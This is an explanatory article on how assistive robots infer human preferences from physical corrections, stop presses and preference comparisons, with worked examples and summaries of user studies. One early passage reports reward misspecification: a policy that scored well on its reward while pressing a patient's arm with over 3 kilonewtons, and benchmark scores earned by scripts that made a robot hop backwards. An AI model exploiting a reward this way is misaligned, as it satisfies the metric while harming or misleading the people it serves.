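# Hierarchical reward learning from human corrections in assistive robots

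## Assistive robots, rewards and corrections

Assistive robots help people with everyday tasks that age, illness or disability has made difficult, such as cleaning, laundry, eating and washing. A robot can complete a task in a way the person dislikes. The person may then correct it by pushing its arm, taking over the controls or pressing the stop button. Hierarchical reward learning from corrections is a group of methods that use these corrections to infer what the person wants at each level of a task: which parts to do, in what order, and how.

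A robot arm is setting a table for someone who cannot easily carry things. It brings a full mug of coffee from the counter, and the shortest path runs over an open laptop. The person pushes the arm aside so that the mug goes round. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, gave people nearly this situation in the laboratory. They point out that the usual controller for an arm that works near people gives way to a push like a spring, then returns to its planned path. The next time the robot brings a mug, it will carry it over the laptop again. For the push to have a lasting effect, the robot's software has to treat it as information about what the person wants.

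### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the arm's joints and the locations of the mug and the laptop. An action is what the robot does next, such as applying a torque at each joint. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through or plans to go through. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state, or the probability of each possible action.

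A reward function scores behaviour, with higher scores for what the person wants more. Losey and colleagues write it, as much of the field does, as a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the mug's tilt or its height above the table, and its weight says how much it counts. If Φ(ξ) stands for the feature totals along a trajectory ξ, and θ for the whole set of weights, the reward of the trajectory is

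R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The robot plans by searching for the trajectory with the highest R. Suppose the software measures only two features of the mug's path, its length and how much of it lies over the laptop, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The straight path has a length of 0.5 and a laptop score of 0.8. The detour has a length of 0.7 and a laptop score of 0. With weights of −1 for length and 0 for the laptop, R is −0.5 for the straight path and −0.7 for the detour, so the robot moves the mug over the laptop. If the laptop's weight changes to −1, R falls to −1.3 for the straight path and stays at −0.7 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. The robot's choice changes only because the weight representing the person's preference has changed, not because the arm has become more skilful.

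### Why hand-written rewards fall short

An engineer could in principle set these numbers by hand. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* that this is difficult in practice because the quantities have different scales and depend on one another, so the engineer has to tune several weights at once. *RDA* (2026), which presents a system for automating the work, attributes the difficulty to using a single number to encode several aims, which often compete. In a home, the right numbers also differ from person to person, and Losey and colleagues note that they can change from day to day.

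A reward can also seem correct and still miss what matters to the person. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a policy for scratching a patient's itch in Assistax, a set of simulated assistive tasks. The policy scored well on the reward that came with the task, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It had been trained on a reward written by an AI model, so having AI write the reward does not remove the problem. On a benchmark for humanoid robots, the researchers also earned high scores for humanlike movement with simple scripts that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock on the spot.

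Two of the researchers also rated recordings of robots, separately judging whether the robot had done the task and whether it had done it as they expected. Their ratings agreed closely on completion (a correlation of 0.83) and much less on manner (0.54). On the assistive tasks, benchmark scores correlated only weakly with the human ratings (0.36 for completion and 0.29 for manner). Two raters are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the 3-kilonewton press does not depend on their ratings. The push at the table concerned how the robot did the task, which a task description usually leaves mostly unstated.

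### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, date the idea to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

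The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts learning a reward with behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy what the person did in each recorded state. Copying is simpler, but a reward carries over to situations the person never showed. Once the reward includes a separate weight for the laptop, for example, the arm can plan a path round the laptop wherever it stands.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is ambiguous because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that, in the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all trajectories equally good, including the one the person chose. Less extreme cases do more harm in practice. *GIFT* (2026) gives an example very close to the mug. Someone who keeps coffee away from a laptop may want the robot to avoid laptops,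 or may want it to keep liquids away from anything that water can ruin. Both readings fit the evidence, but they imply different behaviour when the robot carries a dry plate past the laptop or a full mug past a phone.

People also make mistakes, and software that took every act as perfect would draw wild conclusions from one clumsy push. A common remedy is to assume Boltzmann-rational choice. A person picks option c from a set of options C with probability

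P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the option leads to, and β says how reliably the person picks the better option. Let the detour be worth 2 to the person and the straight path 1, with β = 1. Since exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, the person picks the detour with probability 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 0.73 and the straight path with probability 0.27. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At β = 3 the detour's probability rises to about 0.95.

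The software can use the same formula in reverse to infer what the person wants from a push. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either the person cares about the laptop (reward 2 for the detour, 1 for the straight path), or they just want the coffee soon (reward 1 for the detour, 2 for the straight path). A push towards the detour has probability 0.73 under the laptop hypothesis and 0.27 under the other, so the probability of the laptop hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A second, independent push raises it to about 0.88. If the engineer sets β too high, one or two pushes bring the probability close to 1, even if they were slips of the hand.

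Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently, as Rawat and Rust explain. In the economists' models, the person always picks the best option, but the choice looks random to an observer who cannot see all of the person's reasons. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) instead derive the formula for a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average. They show that demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and switching the robot off can all be treated as choices from a set. With the off switch, the person chooses between stopping the robot where it is and letting it carry on as planned. For a push, the set contains every push the person could have made, and nobody lists them. Jeon and colleagues warn that an engineer who guesses this set wrongly may end up with a worse estimate of the reward.

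### Interventions, corrections and demonstrations

An intervention is any act by which a person interrupts or changes a robot's behaviour, such as pushing the arm, taking over the controls or stopping the robot. A correction is the replacement behaviour that the person shows or imposes during the intervention. At the table, the intervention begins when the person's hand touches the robot's arm, and the correction is the path the mug then takes round the laptop. Someone who only presses the stop button has intervened, but the only correction they have given is for the robot to stay still.

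The timing of a person's intervention and the correction itself can carry different information. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) divides the record of each episode into what the robot did beforehand, the moment the person stepped in, and the correction that followed. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits its model of the person into one part for when to intervene and another for how to act.

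In a full demonstration, by contrast, the person performs the whole task, from the counter to the table, perhaps by guiding the arm or steering it by remote control, and has no robot behaviour to react to. Demonstrations provide a lot of information but take a lot of effort to collect. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, says that adapting a general-purpose robot model usually takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations per task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, add that people may underplay some features of a task because of mental load or physical difficulty. This is a serious drawback when the teacher needs the robot because they find it hard to carry a mug.

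A correction may take only one push, but it starts from wherever the robot had got to and covers only part of the task. Wang argues that it may represent an acceptable recovery, better than what the robot was about to do, rather than the behaviour the person would have chosen from the beginning.

### Three levels at which the task can go wrong

The push past the laptop concerns how the robot carries the mug. In the three main tasks of the first user study by Losey and colleagues, people also corrected how the robot carried a cup, which tilted, travelled too high above the table or passed over a laptop. Setting a table also involves subtasks, which are parts of the task with their own end points, and the robot can pick the wrong subtask or do the right ones in the wrong order.

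*StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the order of steps with a packed lunch. The robot has to open the box, add the chicken and the apple in either order, and only then close it. Closing the box may take the same movement early or late, but it counts as progress only after the food is inside. A reward based only on tilt, height and distance from the laptop cannot express this.

| Level | What goes wrong at the table | What the person's push would mean |
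|---|---|---|
| Subtask | The robot brings coffee, but the person wanted water | Take the mug away |
| Order | The robot brings the mug before anyone has moved the laptop | Wait until the table is clear |
| Manner | The robot brings the right mug at the right time, but over the laptop | Go round |

The same push could have any of the meanings in the table. Software that allows only for errors in how the robot carries out a subtask will treat the push as evidence about the path, so if the person meant "wait", the robot may keep well away from laptops from then on. A hierarchical reward has separate parts for which subtasks the robot chooses and how it carries out each one, so the software can at least represent the two kinds of error separately.

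In hierarchical reward learning from corrections, the levels are levels of a task, but related research also uses "hierarchical" in other ways. Bukharin and colleagues use it for a ranking of feedback signals by importance. Their method compares two trajectories on the most important signal and moves to the next only when the two are nearly equal. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), the hierarchy is statistical, with one model for a population and another for each individual within it. The same structure could describe the residents of a care home, whose tastes overlap but are not identical.

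### Five positions and three disputed points

A short review in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) covers work that treats corrections as partial demonstrations, as evidence about the person's objective, or as preferences. With research on task levels and on missing features added, there are five main positions on what a correction tells a robot:

1. For Losey and colleagues, a correction is noisy evidence about a hidden set of weights, which the robot can update while the task is still under way.
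2. Wang treats a correction as a comparison, which shows only that the person prefers the new behaviour to the old, and draws further comparisons from the moments before the person stepped in.
3. A correction can also serve as an action to imitate, so that the policy learns from it directly, and Bıyık describes a method of this family, MILE, that learns as well from the times when a watching person chose not to intervene.
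4. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that people often plan in levels, and build those levels into the model that infers what people want.
5. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, argue that nobody can express certain preferences by moving the robot, so people need other means as well, such as rearranging the scene.

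The choice among these positions depends on three disputed points. One is how people actually correct robots. The eight participants whom Teegavarapu and colleagues observed often chose actions well short of the best available. Another is whether dividing a reward among levels improves learning enough to justify the work of defining the levels. The last is whether the methods work for assisted people in their own homes. The first study by Losey and colleagues, for example, relied on ten members of a university community, aged 18 to 34, who steered the robot towards an objective the researchers had chosen.

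## Corrections as evidence about a hidden reward

The springlike control that took the mug back over the laptop is called impedance control. Losey and colleagues place it between an arm that keeps to its planned path whatever the person does and one that goes limp on contact so the person can guide it freely. All three approaches treat a push as a disturbance, so the robot's plan doesn't change.

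*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argued that this throws away evidence. In its example, a robot carries a mug from a cabinet to a table, so high that the mug would break if it slipped, and the person pushes the arm down. The robot had planned the best path it could find under its reward function. If the path is wrong, the reward function is probably wrong too, and the push is a clue to what is wrong with it. Some earlier methods also learned from corrections, but they improved only the robot's next attempt. Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the arm to carry the mug lower for the rest of the same trip.

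### The weights as a hidden state

Their method starts from a reward for each moment of the task:

r = θ · φ − λ‖u_H‖²

Here φ contains the features at that moment, each scaled from 0 to 1, and θ contains their weights. The person's push adds a torque u_H at the robot's joints, and the positive number λ sets how much the person's effort lowers the robot's score. Without the effort term, a robot that needed someone to hold its arm in the right place could score as well as one that needed no help.

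The person knows θ and the robot does not. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore treat θ as a hidden part of the state, which turns the task into what mathematicians call a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is the problem of acting well when some of the situation is invisible and the robot has only indirect observations of it. The pushes are the observations. The model that connects them to θ is a version of Boltzmann-rational choice:

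P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ))

where x is the arm's state, u_R is the torque from the robot's own motors, and Q is the total reward from this moment on if the robot behaves as well as possible afterwards. A controller that treats pushes as disturbances in effect assumes that every push is equally likely whatever θ is, so a push can never change its estimate.

Solving this problem exactly would give the ideal response to every push, but it takes far too long. For a seven-joint arm, the problem involves 14 numbers for positions and speeds, plus one for each unknown weight, and the arm has to respond within milliseconds or seconds. Losey and colleagues cite a recent solver that could not exactly solve a toy problem with a four-number state within one second.

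Three approximations simplify the problem. The robot plans as if it will learn θ at the next moment, which separates learning from acting. It keeps a single best estimate of θ rather than a probability for every possible value. It compares whole trajectories instead of calculating Q for every push the person might have made. One drawback is that the robot never makes a move just to find out what the person wants.

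One simulation, with a point robot on a plane and a weight that could only be 0 or 1, was small enough to allow a fuller solution that kept a probability for each weight. Compared with that solution, the simplifications raised regret (the reward lost relative to the best behaviour) only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.62 on a normalised scale.

### From a push to new weights

A push lasts a moment and touches one point of the path, while the reward scores whole trajectories. The software therefore estimates an intended trajectory, the path the person would have liked the robot to follow, by spreading the push along the planned one:

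ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

The planned trajectory is ξ_R and the intended one is ξ_H. U_H is the push at the moment it happens and zero otherwise, μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bend. Suppose the path has five waypoints and the push lowers the middle one by 10 cm. With the A that Losey and colleagues use, the waypoints on either side drop by 5 cm and the two ends stay where they are. Moving only the waypoint that the person touched would create a sudden dip that the person did not intend.

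The next assumption is that the intended trajectory probably has a high reward under the person's θ and stays fairly close to the plan:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ_H; θ) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

To get an actual probability, the software would have to divide by a total over every trajectory the person could have intended, and there are infinitely many. Losey and colleagues approximate the total with Laplace's method, which replaces the exponent near the planned trajectory with a quadratic that is easy to integrate. That gives

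P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ≈ exp(R(ξ_H; θ) − R(ξ_R; θ) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

so a set of weights explains the push well if it makes the intended trajectory much better than the planned one. Taken alone, this would favour ever larger weights, because doubling θ doubles the difference in reward. The method therefore also assumes that θ is probably near its starting value θ₀, with a number α that says how far it may stray. After a series of pushes, which the method treats as independent of one another, the best estimate is the θ that maximises

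Σ θ · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over the pushes. The effort term has disappeared because it does not depend on θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update after each push:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

If the intended trajectory has more of a feature than the planned one, the robot raises that feature's weight in proportion to the difference. It then searches for the best trajectory under the new weights and follows it with the usual springlike controller. It repeats this at every timestep while the person pushes.

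Suppose the robot is carrying a mug, and the two unknown weights are for its closeness to the table and to the person. Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.5. The person pushes the arm down.

| | Closeness to table | Closeness to person |
|---|---|---|
| Planned trajectory | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Intended trajectory | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Change in weight | +0.20 | +0.05 |

Under the new weights, the planned trajectory scores 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.07 and the intended one scores 0.155. The robot looks for the best path overall rather than simply adopting the intended trajectory. It trades these two features off against path length, whose weight stays fixed in the simulations by Losey and colleagues.

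A simpler robot could follow the bent path without learning weights. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where the person wanted to keep coffee away from a laptop. The robot that learned weights avoided the laptop after four corrections. The robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person, because each push fixed only part of the route. A learned weight applies everywhere, so if someone pushes the arm closer to one table, the robot will also stay closer to the next table it passes.

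Losey and colleagues always replan the robot's whole path from the original starting point. Planning from the arm's current position would save computing time, but the robot would then offer no resistance to the person's hand. That resistance lets the person feel where the robot plans to go and whether it needs another push.

### One feature at a time

In the worked example, the person wanted to lower the mug, not bring it nearer. The 0.05 is an accident that happens easily when someone in a chair pulls down on a robot arm in front of them. Ngui and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a laptop. Dragging the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens the path and changes the arm's posture. The update above, which Losey and colleagues call all-at-once learning, treats all these changes as deliberate. The robot then has a reason to bring the mug closer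 to the person, who has to push it away again, and that push may disturb the height.

Losey, Bajcsy and their co-authors proposed a remedy, one-at-a-time learning, in a 2018 conference paper, and the 2021 article derives it in full. The method assumes that the person is trying to change only one feature at any moment. In principle, the software should predict how the best trajectory would change if each feature's weight changed alone, then pick the feature whose predicted change most resembles the observed one. That calculation is too slow to do during a push. If changing a weight mostly affects its own feature, however, the procedure reduces to updating only the feature that changed most.

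In the example, the weights now rise by (0.20, 0), and the mug comes down without coming closer. The person can still correct several things during one task, because the software may choose a different feature at the next timestep.

Losey and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated person who wanted the cup nearer the table but tended to pull it towards their own body. On average, this person corrected the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules produced the same behaviour, as expected, since there was nothing accidental to filter out.

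The rule works only if the intended change is the biggest one. If the push had changed the features by (0.2, 0.3), the software would have raised the weight for closeness to the person by 0.15 and discarded the evidence about height, even though the push was meant to correct the height. Which change is biggest also depends on how the engineer has scaled the features. Losey and colleagues normalise theirs to be equally sensitive, which is easier with two or three features than with the many that matter in a kitchen.

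### What happened when people pushed the arm

The first user study compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that had the same springlike controller but never changed its weights. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and none had used this seven-jointed arm before. After a practice task, each person did the three cup-carrying tasks twice with each robot. Only one weight was wrong in each task, so the two update rules were identical here.

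With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path came closer to the target (p < 0.0001 for all three). On seven-point survey scales, understanding averaged 5.10 for the learning robot and 1.70 for the other robot, and collaboration averaged 4.80 and 1.80. On a scale where a higher score meant less effort, the averages were 5.10 and 1.25.

Some of that gap was bound to appear, because the understanding scale included the statement that the robot had learned from the person's corrections, and the other robot was designed not to learn. The measurements of force and time are stronger evidence. They show that learning from pushes works better than ignoring them, at least when the software is estimating the right weight. They do not compare this model of a push with another model that also learns.

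People found the learning robot no easier to predict. Their average rating for whether they could anticipate its response to a correction was 4.70, compared with 4.90 for the other robot, a difference well within chance. One participant said that after a hard enough push the learning robot seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. Performance improved marginally on a second attempt with the robot that did not learn, but not with the one that did. Losey and colleagues suggest this may mean that the simpler robot is easier to get used to. Someone who depends on a robot every day may care about how easy it is to get used to as much as about the number of pushes it needs.

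The second study compared the two update rules. Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, corrected the same arm as it took a cup from them and put it on a table. The robot's reward had weights for path length, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's orientation. In one task the robot carried the cup too high but at the right angle. In the other, both the height and the angle were wrong.

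When both the height and the cup's angle were wrong, one-at-a-time learning ended with weights closer to the true ones than all-at-once learning did (p < 0.0001), and both features of the resulting path were also closer to their targets. When only the height was wrong, the overall accuracy of the weights did not differ significantly between the two methods. One-at-a-time learning protected the cup's angle, which had been right from the start, but it left the height, the one feature people had been asked to fix, further from the target than all-at-once learning did (p < 0.001).

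Losey and colleagues suggest that updating one feature at a time helps mainly when there is more to teach, and say it is not yet clear which rule is better for simple corrections. One possible mechanism, which the study did not isolate, is that whenever a push happened to tilt the cup more than it lowered it, the software would have updated the angle and learned nothing about the height.

Across both tasks, one-at-a-time learning produced fewer updates in the wrong direction. People also rated it as better at picking out what they meant to change and less likely to make changes they had to undo. But they did not spend less time or use less force correcting the robot, or feel more successful at teaching the task. The researchers had told them in advance how each robot interpreted corrections, so the ratings may partly reflect that explanation.

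The experimenters chose the preferences in the second study too. In both studies, they showed people the original path and the desired one, and asked them to get the robot onto the desired path. In the first study, they also asked people to use as little physical interaction as possible. Choosing the preferences was reasonable, because nobody can measure a robot's error against a preference that exists only in someone's head. But the studies therefore tested only whether people can convey known weights through pushes. The experiments cannot show whether people's own preferences about a mug fit a weighted sum of two or three features.

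The method also needs the right features from the start, a requirement that researchers have since tried to relax. It cannot learn preferences about timing, such as slowing down near the person. Bajcsy and colleagues left open when weights from one task should carry over to another, which matters a great deal for a robot that brings coffee every morning.

### Reading several corrections together

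The update rule treats each push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this fails badly. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. The person wants the bag moved to the other side without being squeezed or stretched, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push redirects one arm and deforms the bag. The second moves the other arm to match and restores the bag's shape.

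Suppose the first push improves progress towards the right spot by 0.3 and worsens the bag's shape by 0.4, and the second improves both by the same amounts. With α = 0.5, all-at-once learning lowers the weight on the bag's shape by 0.2 after the first push, which gives the robot a reason to deform the bag, and raises it by 0.2 after the second. Leaving aside the replanning in between, the robot learns nothing about the bag from the two pushes together, although the person deliberately restored its shape.

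Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of K corrections under each candidate θ:

D(θ) = Σ δ^(K−k) R(ξ_k; θ) − γ Σ ‖a_k‖²

Here ξ_k is the trajectory after the k-th correction, a_k is the push, δ gives earlier trajectories less weight, and γ sets the penalty on effort. The intermediate trajectories matter because people will not usually crush the groceries just to finish correcting sooner. The effort term makes any θ less likely if some of the pushes would have been pointless under it.

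The software then compares D(θ) with the highest score that any sequence of K pushes could have reached under the same θ. Even a person who cares about the bag's shape cannot avoid deforming it a little, so a sequence that deforms it briefly and then restores it is close to the best available. Because of this comparison, the software does not treat such a sequence as evidence that the person is indifferent to the bag's shape. Finding the best possible sequence is slow because it involves choosing both when and how to push. Li and colleagues do this in advance for a sample of candidate weights, so during the task the software only has to score what the person did.

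Nine people corrected the two real arms, in five episodes each, and the software had to identify which of three candidate rewards was right. It succeeded 82% of the time when it treated the corrections as a sequence, 53% when it compared only the final trajectory with the original, and 31% when it treated each correction as independent, which is about what guessing would give. Accuracy varied widely between people (the standard deviation for the sequence method was 22 percentage points), but the gap between the methods is still large.

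In a separate experiment, 15 people steered simulated robots in a web browser. The sequence method again did best overall. But with a single robot, the final trajectory was about as informative as the full sequence, because people could correct the path almost completely. Interpreting corrections together seems to help mainly when one correction can't fix the whole path. As in the earlier studies, the researchers chose the preferences and explained them to the participants. Choosing among three candidates is also much easier than estimating a full set of weights.

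### Every intervention as a choice

Reward-rational choice, the account by Jeon and colleagues, covers pushes and the other ways a person can intervene. Besides the set of options, the engineer has to specify a grounding, which is a rule that turns each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is needed because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a button press.

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
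|---|---|---|
| Pushes the arm | Every possible displacement of the arm | The planned path, bent by that displacement |
| Supplies an improved path | The new path or the robot's own | The path itself |
| Switches the robot off | Off, or do nothing | Stay still from now on, or finish the plan |
| Gives a demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |

The method of Bajcsy and colleagues corresponds to the first row. The bent path always starts and ends where the planned path did, which limits what the method can learn in tasks with several levels. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot that crosses a room with a rug. The robot can infer from a correction that the person dislikes the rug, but it can infer nothing about the destination, because every available correction leads to the same place. Similarly, a person at the table might push the mug away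 because they wanted water. Since every option in the software's set still delivers the coffee, the software can only interpret the push as information about the route.

The account also runs into a practical problem. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that many of its formulas are hard to apply directly, since they call for a very large or even infinite set of choices. Losey and colleagues got round this with Laplace's method. Switching off has only two options, so its formula needs no approximation:

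P(off) = exp(β × r(stay still)) / [exp(β × r(stay still)) + exp(β × r(finish the plan))]

Both trajectories are identical up to the moment of the stop, so the reward from that part cancels. A stop shows that the person expected the rest of the plan to be worse than having the robot stand still. It doesn't show what the robot should have done instead.

Suppose the robot's plan has ten timesteps. The mug is over the laptop during steps 4, 5 and 6, and it reaches the person at step 10. Getting the coffee is worth 2. Each step over the laptop subtracts 1 from the reward if the person cares about the laptop, and nothing otherwise. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, and β = 1. The person presses the button at step 3, just before the mug reaches the laptop. Staying still is worth 0. Finishing the plan is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to someone who cares about the laptop and 2 to someone who does not.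 The probability of a stop is therefore 0.73 if the person cares about the laptop and 0.12 if not, so the probability that the person cares rises from 0.5 to 0.86.

Now suppose the person is slower and presses the button at step 5. In the model, "off" means that the arm stays where it is until the end, so the mug hovers over the laptop from step 4 to step 10. For someone who cares about the laptop, that is worth −7, while finishing the plan is still worth −1. Such a person would therefore press the button now with a probability of only 0.0025, and the estimated probability that the person cares about the laptop falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. Pressing the button late has led to almost the opposite conclusion about what the person wants. The inference depends heavily on how the model defines "off", which is easy to overlook. An engineer could avoid this error by defining it differently, for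 instance by assuming that someone will soon take the mug away.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, model a stop in another way. In their model, the chance that the person stops the robot at a given step grows with how far its recent actions have fallen short of the best ones:

chance of a stop = 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall)

where λ now measures how unforgiving the person is. With λ = 0.5 and a shortfall of 1 for each step over the laptop, the chance is 0.39 at the first such step and 0.63 at the second, provided the person has not already stopped the robot. Someone who does not mind the laptop sees no shortfall and has no reason to stop. A late stop therefore counts in favour of the laptop hypothesis, as common sense suggests it should. Baur and colleagues tested the model with simulated feedback, so the results do not show how well it describes real people.

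A stop carries little information, however an engineer models it. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of simulated feedback narrow the range of possible rewards in a small grid world. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the range most, corrections less and stops least. With unlimited feedback, corrections narrowed it more than demonstrations did, and stops still narrowed it least. They also proved that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave several rewards possible. A robot that someone has corrected only at one table may therefore still have the wrong weights, and the error may show only when the robot works in another room.

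Jeon and colleagues found that the kind of intervention a person chooses is also evidence about the reward. Someone who could have pushed the arm but pressed the stop button instead has, in effect, judged that stopping was better than any push. In one simulation, a robot was heading for lava, and every available correction would still have taken it through the lava. Software that took the rejected corrections into account assigned a higher probability to lava being bad than software that used only the stop. In another layout, where a correction could avoid the lava, the person's choice not to press the button showed how much reaching the goal mattered to them.

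Assuming that people choose deliberately between stopping and correcting can also make the learned rewards worse. They were noticeably worse when simulated people chose at random, and Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption for people who choose poorly between kinds of feedback. They add that the model could include the effort each kind demands. This looks essential in assistive robotics, where a person may press the stop button only because they cannot reach the arm or are not strong enough to move it.

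## Corrections as comparisons, and what their timing reveals

When someone pushes a mug away from a laptop, the method of Losey and colleagues converts the push into new weights, using a list of features and a guess at the whole path the person had in mind. A more cautious reading, which needs neither, is that the correction is only better than what the robot was about to do. This kind of comparison between two pieces of behaviour is called a preference pair, and software can collect many pairs and look for a reward function that ranks them correctly. The timing of the correction can supply more pairs, because the person let the robot carry on until then.

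### Comparing a correction with its neighbours

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2024) represents the reward as a neural network that takes the positions of the robot and nearby objects and returns a score. An engineer can add features but does not have to. The network has many numbers to adjust, and one correction provides only one pair, so the software makes extra pairs. It randomly bends the corrected stretch of movement into smooth variations, much as Losey and colleagues spread a push along a path, and assumes that the person prefers the original correction to each variation.

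Each correction counts as better than the stretch it replaced and better than nearby bent versions of it. The software treats each comparison as a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with β = 1. Training reduces the penalty −log P over all the pairs, where P is the probability of the person's preference under the network's current scores. If the correction and the original movement score the same, P is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. If the correction scores 1 point more, P rises to 0.73 and the penalty falls to 0.31.

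By using the bent neighbours, Mehta and Losey again make a strong assumption, that what people show is, on average, better than the alternatives close to it. Someone who pushes a mug clear of a laptop almost certainly prefers the result to the original path, but may not care whether the mug passes a centimetre further left. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that the assumption fails when a person has a persistent bias. For example, if a teacher cannot reach the far side of a table, all their demonstrations may stop short of it. That teacher could still watch two movements and say which is better, and the method accepts rankings as well as demonstrations and corrections. It does not generate bent neighbours for a ranked movement, which may only be the less bad of two.

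Mehta and Losey tested what happens when the engineer's list of features is incomplete. Ten simulated people taught a real robot arm three tasks, each with one demonstration and 19 corrections. One rival method, like that of Losey and colleagues, learned weights for the features it had. The other, FERL, first learned missing features from extra demonstrations. The table compares the neural network's final regret with that of the two rival methods.

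| Features given in advance | Stay close to the table | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No clear difference | Worse than FERL, no clear difference from weight learning | Worse than both |
| One missing | Better than FERL, no clear difference from weight learning | Better than both | Better than both |
| None | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

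With one feature missing, the weight-learning robot could represent only the distance to its destination. It therefore treated a push away from the laptop as information about where to stop, and further pushes could not correct the error. When the engineer had listed every feature that mattered, the neural network did worse than the weight-learning robot because it still had to learn that those features were the important ones. A kitchen is more like the second or third row of the table than the first, but the simulated people in this test always corrected towards a known reward.

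Mehta and Losey also ran a study with 15 people from a university campus. Each person taught a robot arm one task with four methods, giving six inputs per method. The new method had lower regret than two of the three other methods on two tasks, and lower regret than all three on the remaining task. But it received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, while the other methods received mostly or only demonstrations, or a mixture of demonstrations and rankings. The study therefore cannot show how much the corrections contributed.

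In a simulation that tested each kind of input separately, corrections led to lower regret than demonstrations. Mehta and Losey attribute this to the timing of the updates. The robot updated its reward after each correction, so the next one could address the remaining errors, whereas all the demonstrations came before the first update.

### Pairs from before and after the intervention

Wang and Tesca Fitzgerald claim only that a correction is better than the rest of the robot's plan, not that it is better than its neighbours. The software compares the correction and the plan by value, meaning how acceptable the robot's behaviour seems to the person at a given moment. It can compare the average value of each, or divide both into 30 matching moments and compare each pair.

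The movement before the intervention provides a second set of pairs, but only with an assumption about what the person was thinking. Wang tests two such assumptions. In the falling-value model, the robot's behaviour looks a little worse to the person at every step until they intervene. In the peak-and-drop model, it seems to improve up to some point and then get worse.

In the earlier ten-step trip, the mug is over the laptop during steps 4, 5 and 6, and the person intervenes at step 5.

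| Model | Pairs from steps 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Falling value | 1 better than 2, 2 better than 3, 3 better than 4, 4 better than 5 |
| Peak and drop, with the peak at step 3 | 2 better than 1, 3 better than 2, 3 better than 4, 4 better than 5 |

The falling-value model has an odd implication here, since nothing had gone wrong by step 2. The peak-and-drop model suits the example better, but nobody can observe the peak. The software has to estimate where it was, fit a value function, use that function to improve the estimate, and repeat until the estimated peaks stop changing.

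The likelihood of a pair under a value function V is

P(a is better than b) = Φ((V(a) − V(b)) / σ)

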